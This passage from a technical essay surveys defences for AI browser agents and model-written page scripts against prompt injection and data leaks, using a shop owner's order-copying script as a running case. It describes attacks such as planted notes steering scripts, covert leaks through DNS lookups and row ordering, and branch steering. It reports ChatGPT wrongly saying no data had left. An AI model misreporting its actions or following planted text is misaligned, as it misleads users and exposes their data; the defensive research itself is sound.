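Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has a JavaScript tool of this kind. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that planted text could turn the tool against accounts where the user was logged in. The security company reported this twice. The first report was closed as "informative", and Anthropic said on 27 January 2026 that the second was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. Zenity Labs wrote that the risk remained at publication. Anthropic's newer models resist planted instructions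 much better, so such an attack is less likely to start, but the code can still reach just as much once it runs.

The opposing view is that the host should deny the script direct access to the page and instead offer it a few operations, such as `readOrder`. Zechner worried that models would use such functions less well than the browser's own. But by May 2026, Arjun reported that although models used to make small errors that stopped the code from running, even Gemini Flash, which rtrvr uses for most of its work, now writes usable code for rtrvr's operations on nearly every call. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for a small set of operations.

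Limited coverage is the more lasting drawback. When a site's rules stop rtrvr from running code near the page, a script that uses `document` directly can't move to the sandbox, and the model has to use rtrvr's page actions instead. Someone also has to write a function like `readOrder` for each kind of page. rtrvr avoids some of this work with a general `extract` operation, which can have a model read the page and return the requested details. But the model then reads the delivery note while the script runs. The note can't add a call to an existing script, but it can corrupt the values the script receives, and the script may use those values to decide what to do next.

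A general click operation would undo the benefit. If the shop owner's script can click anything on the page, it can send the seventh customer's message as easily as a script with access to the whole document.

### Missing isolation in agentic browsers

A host could also run the work in a separate browser, away from the user's logins. Trail of Bits recommended this in January 2026 after testing several agentic browsers, which have an AI agent built in. It did not name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so nobody outside can check which of them have improved. It sorted the failures into four classes by the direction in which data moved:

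| Failure | What happens | Remedy that addresses it most directly | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text enters the conversation with the model | Show the user the exact text first; in the longer term, let only a model without tools read it | People skim long documents; the second method is still research |
| Context in | Private data from a site enters the conversation | Run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins | The agent can't use those accounts unless the user signs in again |
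| Reverse context in | The agent uses the conversation to change something on a site or in the browser, such as which account is logged in | The same separate browser | The same |
| Context out | Data from the conversation leaves in a request | Limit where the agent may send requests, depending on what it has read | Blocks tasks that involve two sites |

Trail of Bits also suggests replacing broad tools with a separate tool for each service. This makes each tool easier to control, but a browser might need dozens of them and would still work poorly on an unfamiliar site.

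The separate browser would stop the attack on the shop owner, but it would also break her script, which could no longer open the orders. Arjun objects that the host would have to copy her cookies to the other browser or keep a second browser logged in. Either choice restores the access the separation was meant to remove.

To control outgoing data, the browser extends the same-origin rule to the agent. It keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent may not send any requests, because no one can tell which of them influenced the model.

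This rule is both too strict and too loose for the shop owner's case. Once the agent has read an order and opened the spreadsheet, the list contains two origins and the agent can't add a row. If the agent has read only the shop's pages, it can still send requests to the shop, including the message to the seventh customer.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the rule. Its system, SOPGuard, labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one, so the shop owner could approve her spreadsheet and finish the job. In the paper's tests, SOPGuard eliminated unauthorised transfers between origins and added 2.07% to 5.79% to the running time.

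SOPGuard was designed only for transfers between origins, and it did much worse in a test that included other attacks. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran it against 56 attacks, 26 of which stayed within one origin. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls what the model does as soon as it reads planted instructions. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

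### Google's design for Chrome's agent

Google has tried a middle course in Chrome, where its Gemini model can click and type on the user's behalf. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the planning model reads the pages and may follow an instruction planted in them, so components that don't see the pages' unfiltered text check the actions it proposes.

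The first component selects the origins relevant to the user's task and sorts them into two sets, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also act. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside these sets, Chrome withholds the frame's content from the model. Before the agent goes to a new origin, a model checks whether the task needs it. Chrome also allows web addresses that the model writes itself only if they are known public ones, since a made-up address can contain private data.

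A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then judges whether each action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action. If it rejects the action, the planning model has to find another way and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

The last check is the user's confirmation. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on its list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. The model never receives the password. The agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, which is a weaker commitment because Chrome first has to recognise the step as consequential.

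The first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act, so it was simpler than the full design. Parker describes automated attacks that Google uses to test the system but gives no success rates, so outsiders have no published basis for judging how well the layers work together.

Chrome can hide an advertiser's frame, but many advertisers and other outside companies run scripts that write directly into the page, and the browser treats what they write as the site's own. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) measured this gap by tracing elements on 1,270 real pages to their authors. The browser's usual method attributed 58.7% of the third parties' elements to the site itself.

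The origin sets don't help prevent the message to the seventh customer, because the agent needs to read the shop's site and the delivery note is part of the shop's own page. If the agent worked by clicking and the user had only asked it to copy totals, the critic would have a good chance of rejecting a click on "Send message". Chrome would probably ask the user as well.

The same critic would have more trouble checking a generated script, because the host starts forty lines of code in one action. If the critic is told only that a script will run on the shop's page, it can't detect that the script sends a message. If it receives the code, it is no longer shielded from web content, because the model may have copied the note's wording into a comment or string. The critic could check each change as the script attempts it, but the host would then have to intercept those changes, which is most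 of what a broker does.

### Rules on the page's requests

In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) check the requests that the browser sends to the site's server, rather than restricting the page itself. A request to GitLab's address for adding a login key identifies the action, which the position of a click does not. Checking requests also makes it less important how an agent reaches an action. In an early experiment, they blocked an agent from going directly to a site, and it got there through a search engine.

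The site publishes an "agent sitemap", which matches types of request to named actions such as "PlaceOrder". The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, write policies that allow an action, forbid it, or allow it under a condition, such as a total of at most $50. Before reading any page, a model selects the fewest policies that cover the user's task, and the user confirms them. A Chrome extension checks every request and blocks any that the policies don't allow. It can also count requests, because a $50 limit alone would permit two $49 orders.

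Meng and colleagues tested how well three models selected policies for 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks. Each model chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. Accuracy was lower, at 81% to 97%, on the 32 shopping tasks where the models also had to fill in details such as a price limit.

The security test used two ordinary GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and voting for it. It then ran 12 programs written to carry out an attacker's goals directly, such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. The extension blocked all 12. This test is unusually relevant to generated scripts because the attacks were programs and no model had a chance to refuse. But every attack needed an action that the chosen policies didn't allow, so the result shows that the filter works but is little evidence of how many real attacks it would catch.

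The checks add little time, far less than an agent usually spends waiting for its model. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without the extension, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300 entries.

If the shop had such a sitemap, this would be the best protection so far against a script with full access to the page. Copying totals doesn't require sending messages, so the policies wouldn't allow the script to send any, and the extension would block the message whether the script pressed the button or sent the request itself.

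The protection disappears if the task involves sending messages. Suppose the shop owner asks for a script to message all ten customers about a delay. The policies must now allow messages, and ceLLMate doesn't check their contents, so the script can put the other nine customers' addresses in the message to the seventh. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and regard it as common to all permission systems.

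A script with free access to the page can also rewrite values that a policy depends on before they are checked. Some of these values, such as the total of an Amazon order, appear only in the page, so ceLLMate reads them there. This attack is outside Meng and colleagues' threat model, which assumes an agent limited to actions such as clicking, typing and navigating. Such an agent can't easily falsify the total. A host that used their method for generated scripts would have to take such values from the request or the server. It would also need a rule for WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates, because ceLLMate doesn't cover them.

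Someone must also write the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, with 51 functions for GitLab. They expect websites to publish their own sitemaps to protect users, but a small shop's software supplier may take years to do so, or may never do it.

### Checks within one page

Two recent designs restrict actions within a page without needing anything from the site. In *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a model judges each button or form field separately, from its own text and the elements that enclose it. The delivery note is elsewhere on the page, so it can't influence the decision about the message button. Prismata then hides from the agent whatever the task doesn't need, and rejects attempts to use it. In the main tests, the attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent completed 26.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 29.9% without Prismata, which is a fairly small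 drop, though the agent performed poorly even without it.

Iqbal also shows the model one element at a time and permits only what that element can normally do. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past the planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. Those that got past could at most produce a question for the user. The restriction disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

These results don't apply to unrestricted code running in the page. Prismata filters the copy of the page that it gives to the agent but leaves the live page unchanged, so an injected script would still find the message button and could press it. Villa and Tan avoid this problem by giving the agent no action that runs arbitrary JavaScript. Zverev and colleagues' defence, SPIDES, always blocks tools that run code because it can't determine their effects in advance.

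The strongest results on live pages therefore come from agents that choose from a fixed set of actions. That favours narrow operations but doesn't rule out generated scripts. The model can still write a loop that goes through ten orders, as long as each step on the page is a call the host can check and the script doesn't use `document` directly.

### A test that would settle it

None of these studies compares free page access with narrow operations using the same model and tasks, so the gain in safety and the loss in coverage from narrow operations are still unmeasured.

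Developers could measure coverage fairly easily by taking a random sample of the public scripts on Tweeks, which people made because they wanted them, and trying to rewrite each one with a fixed set of perhaps twenty operations. Scripts that hide a pop-up or copy a table would probably be easy to rewrite, while those that rebuild a page's layout might need access to the whole document.

The security test could start from MicroNet, the collection of 28 linked test websites that Zverev and colleagues built for SPIDES. It has 56 ordinary tasks as well as the 56 attacks. The testers would run generated scripts in three arrangements:

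- free page access, with a site list, a critic and user approval;
- free page access, with ceLLMate's rules on requests;
- narrow operations only.

Whenever the model had read planted text, the testers would replace its script with the attacker's, so that a weak boundary would show even if the model hadn't followed the text. They would count completed tasks, successful attacks and questions to the user, and report single-site attacks separately. For those attacks, they would need to separate tasks that only read the site from tasks that write to it, because ceLLMate's protection depends heavily on the difference.

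Real people should answer the approval screens, because Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who can tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and the studies of approval suggest that few people can.

The test would also need more attacks. Even if MicroNet's 26 single-site attacks were a random sample of such attacks and all of them failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 attacks without a success.

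If narrow operations covered nearly all the sampled scripts and stopped many more of the single-site attacks, there would be little reason to give generated code access to the whole page. If they covered only half, many users would keep installing extensions that allow full access, and getting sites to publish the rules that ceLLMate needs would be more useful.

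## Whether permitted calls can be combined to do harm

Narrow operations let the host check every step, but two steps that are each harmless can do damage together. The shop owner's grant lets her script read ten order pages and add ten rows to the spreadsheet "Orders 2026". Suppose she once shared the spreadsheet with an outside bookkeeper who no longer works for her. The script copies ten names and totals, the broker finds a matching rule for each of the twenty calls, and the former bookkeeper can now read her customers' names. Nobody planted an instruction, and the script did what she asked. The broker checks each call against the grant, which doesn't cover who can open the spreadsheet.

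An attacker can use the same gap if the grant is slightly looser and allows new rows in any of her spreadsheets. The delivery note could then lead the model to choose a spreadsheet that the attacker can open.

The steps can also happen in different runs. If a script copies a customer's text into the spreadsheet this week, a model that reads the spreadsheet next week may follow an instruction in that text, even though both runs stayed within their grants. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages.

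### What a monitor can enforce

Part of this difficulty is mathematical. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied every mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Anderson's reference monitor is one, and so is the shop owner's broker. Let Π be the set of all runs that a program could produce. A monitor can enforce a policy P only if the policy has the form

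P(Π) = p(σ) holds for every run σ in Π

where p is a test that looks at one run by itself. Two more conditions follow from how monitors work. Once a run has failed the test, nothing later may make it pass, because the program might stop there. A run that fails must also do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and "the script never adds an eleventh row" is an example.

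The calls made in a single run are not enough to establish whether a script leaked a secret, so secrecy is not a safety property. Suppose the script reads the seventh order, whose total is 48.20, and writes 48.20 in a cell that an outsider can see. It may have copied the total, or it may write 48.20 every time because that is the shop's standard charge. The broker receives the same two calls in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the script would have written if the total had been different.

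The usual definition of secrecy, called noninterference, therefore compares two runs. If two starting situations s and t look the same to an outsider, the results must look the same too:

s ~ t ⇒ run(s) ~ run(t)

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a version for AI agents that compares probabilities instead of single results, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also blocks some harmless behaviour. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. To enforce this, the monitor only has to remember whether a read has happened. Applied to the shop owner's script, this rule would block even the first row. Under a milder rule, a script that has read an order could no longer write to any spreadsheet that an outsider can open. That would have kept the names from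 the bookkeeper, but it would also have blocked a harmless heading row. The host can add such a rule to the broker's existing ones, because Schneider shows that several monitors together enforce all of their policies.

### Willison's three ingredients

Willison's rule of thumb in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) is that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. The shop owner's example meets all three conditions: the orders are private, a customer wrote the delivery note, and data can leave through a shared spreadsheet.

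Willison gives the example of a tool that connects AI agents to GitHub. It could read public reports that anyone can file, read private projects, and propose changes in a way that revealed private data. Each function was useful and permitted. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several makers. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

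His rule covers theft by an attacker. Data can also leak by accident if a script can read private data and send it out, which is how the former bookkeeper got the names without any hostile text. An instruction to delete orders can do harm even if the script can't send data anywhere.

### Closing the way out

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes the third ingredient. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026, aimed at executives and security teams, and began offering it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also limits or turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode, network access from Canvas, live connections to other services, file downloads, and images in responses, since loading an image can send data out.

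Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injection. OpenAI's help page, quoted in *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026), warns that an instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect what ChatGPT does and how accurate its answer is. Willison still approves of the design because the route for sending data out is the easiest part of an attack to remove without making the system much less useful, and the mode removes it with fixed rules that an attacker's prompts can't override. He adds that the mode's existence implies the default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

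This approach suits a loan calculator but not the shop owner's script, which needs a live connection to her spreadsheet. OpenAI lets an organisation's administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode. If an administrator allowed new rows, her job would be possible again, but so would the route to the bookkeeper.

### Two channels that seemed harmless

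Blocking data from leaving works only if the designers have found every way it can leave, and they missed the pop-up flaw in Lockdown Mode. Two other leaks came through channels that the designers had left open for ordinary use.

The first was the Cowork leak through Anthropic's own file service. The proxy checked each request's destination, but it did not check whose account the request used until the flaw was repaired.

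Check Point Research found the second case in the environment where ChatGPT runs code on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections there but left domain name lookups working because the environment normally used them. ChatGPT treated the environment as closed, so it showed no approval screen when data left through the lookups. When asked directly, it said the data had not been sent anywhere. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026.

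### CaMeL

A host that has to leave a way out open can instead track where each piece of data came from and who may see it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this with a plan that the model writes in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the contents of a page, message or file.
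2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps whatever the tools return in variables.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, a second, "quarantined" model extracts it. This model can't use tools, so a planted instruction can change the extracted value but can't start an action.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the tags over to anything computed from it.
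5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses it.

In the shop owner's case, each customer's name would have a tag that permits only the owner to read it. The policy would compare the tag with the list of people who can open the spreadsheet and block the row because the bookkeeper is on that list.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the collection that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent, while completing a comparable share of tasks. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in completed tasks when it tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent directs four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and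 by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' security test, based on AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that reduction came from two older models. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. For the newest models, these tests show a clear downside and very little benefit. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt their wording have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so their figures measure the effect of the fixed plan and not the tags, and those settings would have let the row go to the bookkeeper.

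The remaining 0.2% came from agents giving each other work. One agent put text from a web page into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as the user's own words. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data separately and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack then succeeded, but completion of professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points. A browser extension needs the same separation if a generated script can send page text to another model that has tools.

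Nikolaou and colleagues object that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, although security depends on the whole run. Their extension turns the program into a diagram of its possible states and checks every path before anything runs, so Schneider's limit on monitors doesn't apply to it. It can also require that something eventually happens, for example that every open ticket gets closed, which a monitor can't enforce by stopping a program. But it rejects some safe programs, because it treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times.

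### Fixing the script before it reads a page

CaMeL's program closely resembles a generated script. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to websites in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Their agent, Baya, writes a Python program from the user's request and a list of the site's operations before it opens any live page. If the program fails, the model receives only a restricted error report, so that page text can't reach it through the error.

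Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks. An ordinary agent with access to the sites' programming interfaces completed 66.7%, and one that used only the browser completed 55.1%. In a separate security test, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the ordinary agents. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60 for the ordinary agents. Chow and colleagues also had to build each site's list of operations by hand, the same work `readOrder` requires.

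These results are encouraging for generated scripts because safety here did not reduce usefulness. But Baya only prevents page text from adding operations. Chow and colleagues leave data flow out of scope, so a program that copies names into a shared spreadsheet would pass.

Some tasks also can't be planned in advance, such as "do whatever my boss's email says". Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no such tasks in the collection they based their own on, but real work may include them. In AgentDojo, about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks need different calls depending on what the agent reads, though this broader category includes simple choices a program could make.

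### FIDES

That count comes from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their system, FIDES, was built at Microsoft and lets the model choose each step as it goes along. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether an outsider could have influenced it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

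readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If a tool returns something that would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES hides it behind a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them. The design can limit that answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little influence over it, though Costa and colleagues did not use this limit in their tests. Before a call, FIDES checks that an action with consequences does not result from untrusted text, and that data goes only to a destination whose readers are all allowed to see it.

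The tests used AgentDojo and GPT-4o. The last row is a simple average of the four areas.

| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

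Costa and colleagues corrected the benchmark's misjudged cases and found that 152 attacks had succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either agent with checks. So the checks provided the security, and FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness by hiding the data. With o1, a stronger but now old model, FIDES's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent's under the same checks.

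The perfect security score depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. That is a fair way to test the checks, but a real host doesn't know beforehand which fields attackers will use.

FIDES also controls what a call contains but not what an observer can learn from the choice or order of calls. Suppose the bookkeeper may see the totals but not the customers' phone numbers. Ten rows can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so a script could encode any six-digit number in their order alone. The broker can prevent this by sorting the rows itself. Preventing all such signals would require full noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. After the agent has read something secret, noninterference would forbid almost any action that an outsider can see.

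### Labels for browser scripts

SPIDES, the defence by Zverev and colleagues, relies on site operators to label each part of a web page with who may read it and whether the operator vouches for it. In tests on MicroNet, agents with SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. However, SPIDES treats any unlabelled part of a trusted site as both trustworthy and public. If the shop's software supplier forgot to label the delivery-note box, SPIDES would trust the note as if the shop had written it.

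An extension with narrow operations can supply the labels, because the developer who writes `readOrder` knows which field is the customer's name. Following the labels through the script is harder. CaMeL can follow them because its own interpreter carries out every step. If the browser's engine runs the script, the broker receives only the requests and can't determine which order a value came from. A developer could add tags to an interpreter such as JailJS, but it would then run even more slowly.

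A simpler method is to keep one label for the whole run and assume that everything the script sends may contain anything it has read. The ordinary agent with checks worked much like this, and its average fell from 84.3% to 41.9%, so the method can greatly reduce performance. It doesn't hinder the shop owner when she copies orders, because all ten orders have the same permitted readers and go to one place.

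It would block the task that ceLLMate failed on, messaging all ten customers about a delay, because after reading ten addresses the script could send messages only to the shop owner. The host can avoid this by running the script ten times, each time with one order and permission to message only that customer. Each run then has no other customer's address to leak. This works only if the model wrote the script before reading the orders. Otherwise, the model could have put the addresses into the code.

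### Naming the readers in the grant

For the original task, the easiest fix is a more specific grant. It can name both the spreadsheet and the people allowed to read it, here the shop owner and her current staff. The broker checks the sharing list before it adds a row. If the list includes anyone else, such as the bookkeeper, the broker stops and shows the owner the name. She can then remove that person or approve the exception.

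This check covers only the moment when data is written to the spreadsheet. She may share the spreadsheet next month, or it may automatically email each new row to someone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists effects hidden behind a valid request and the meaning of free text as open problems.

### Harm that breaks no rule about data

Labels don't help when the script sends the wrong data to the right place, such as totals from before the discount. Chow and colleagues give the example of a seller whose text leads an agent to buy a counterfeit. The user asked for a purchase, so she authorised the call.

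An attacker can also influence which part of a fixed program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and shows that a fake button can lead an agent to take a dangerous path that its own plan allows. Suppose the shop owner asks for a script that refunds every order with a cancellation request in its note. A customer who has already received the goods can write "please cancel" and get a refund. FIDES's strict rule would block this refund, along with the honest ones, because untrusted text triggered it. The owner has to decide whether a customer's word is enough, perhaps up to a certain amount, and the broker can then enforce that limit.

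### A test with pairs of runs

No published test compares these remedies on AI-written scripts doing real tasks in a browser. MicroNet comes closest, but its sites are artificial and perfectly labelled, and SPIDES blocks tools that run code.

A better test could get around Schneider's limit by running each script twice, on two copies of a shop, a mailbox and a spreadsheet service that differ only in their private data. Testers would then compare everything an outsider's account can see, including the number and order of rows. Any difference is a leak, even if the script has disguised the data. If a model takes part during the run, testers would have to repeat each run many times and compare how often each result appears.

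The test tasks should come from requests that people have made to browser extensions. Each task would run under four setups: a plain grant, a block on sending data out, named readers with one label per run, and a tag on every value. People who have not seen the attacks should write the labels. The attacks should use only calls that the grant permits, and some runs should contain no attack, only a spreadsheet that the user has shared too widely. The testers would count leaks, completed tasks and questions to the user.

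The most useful comparison is between the last two arrangements, because one label per run works with any browser engine, while tags on every value need a special interpreter. MicroNet's 56 tasks are too few for this comparison, since they leave a completion rate of 80% uncertain by about ten points either way. Reliably telling 80% from 75% would take roughly 1,100 tasks in each arrangement, or fewer if all the arrangements use the same tasks.
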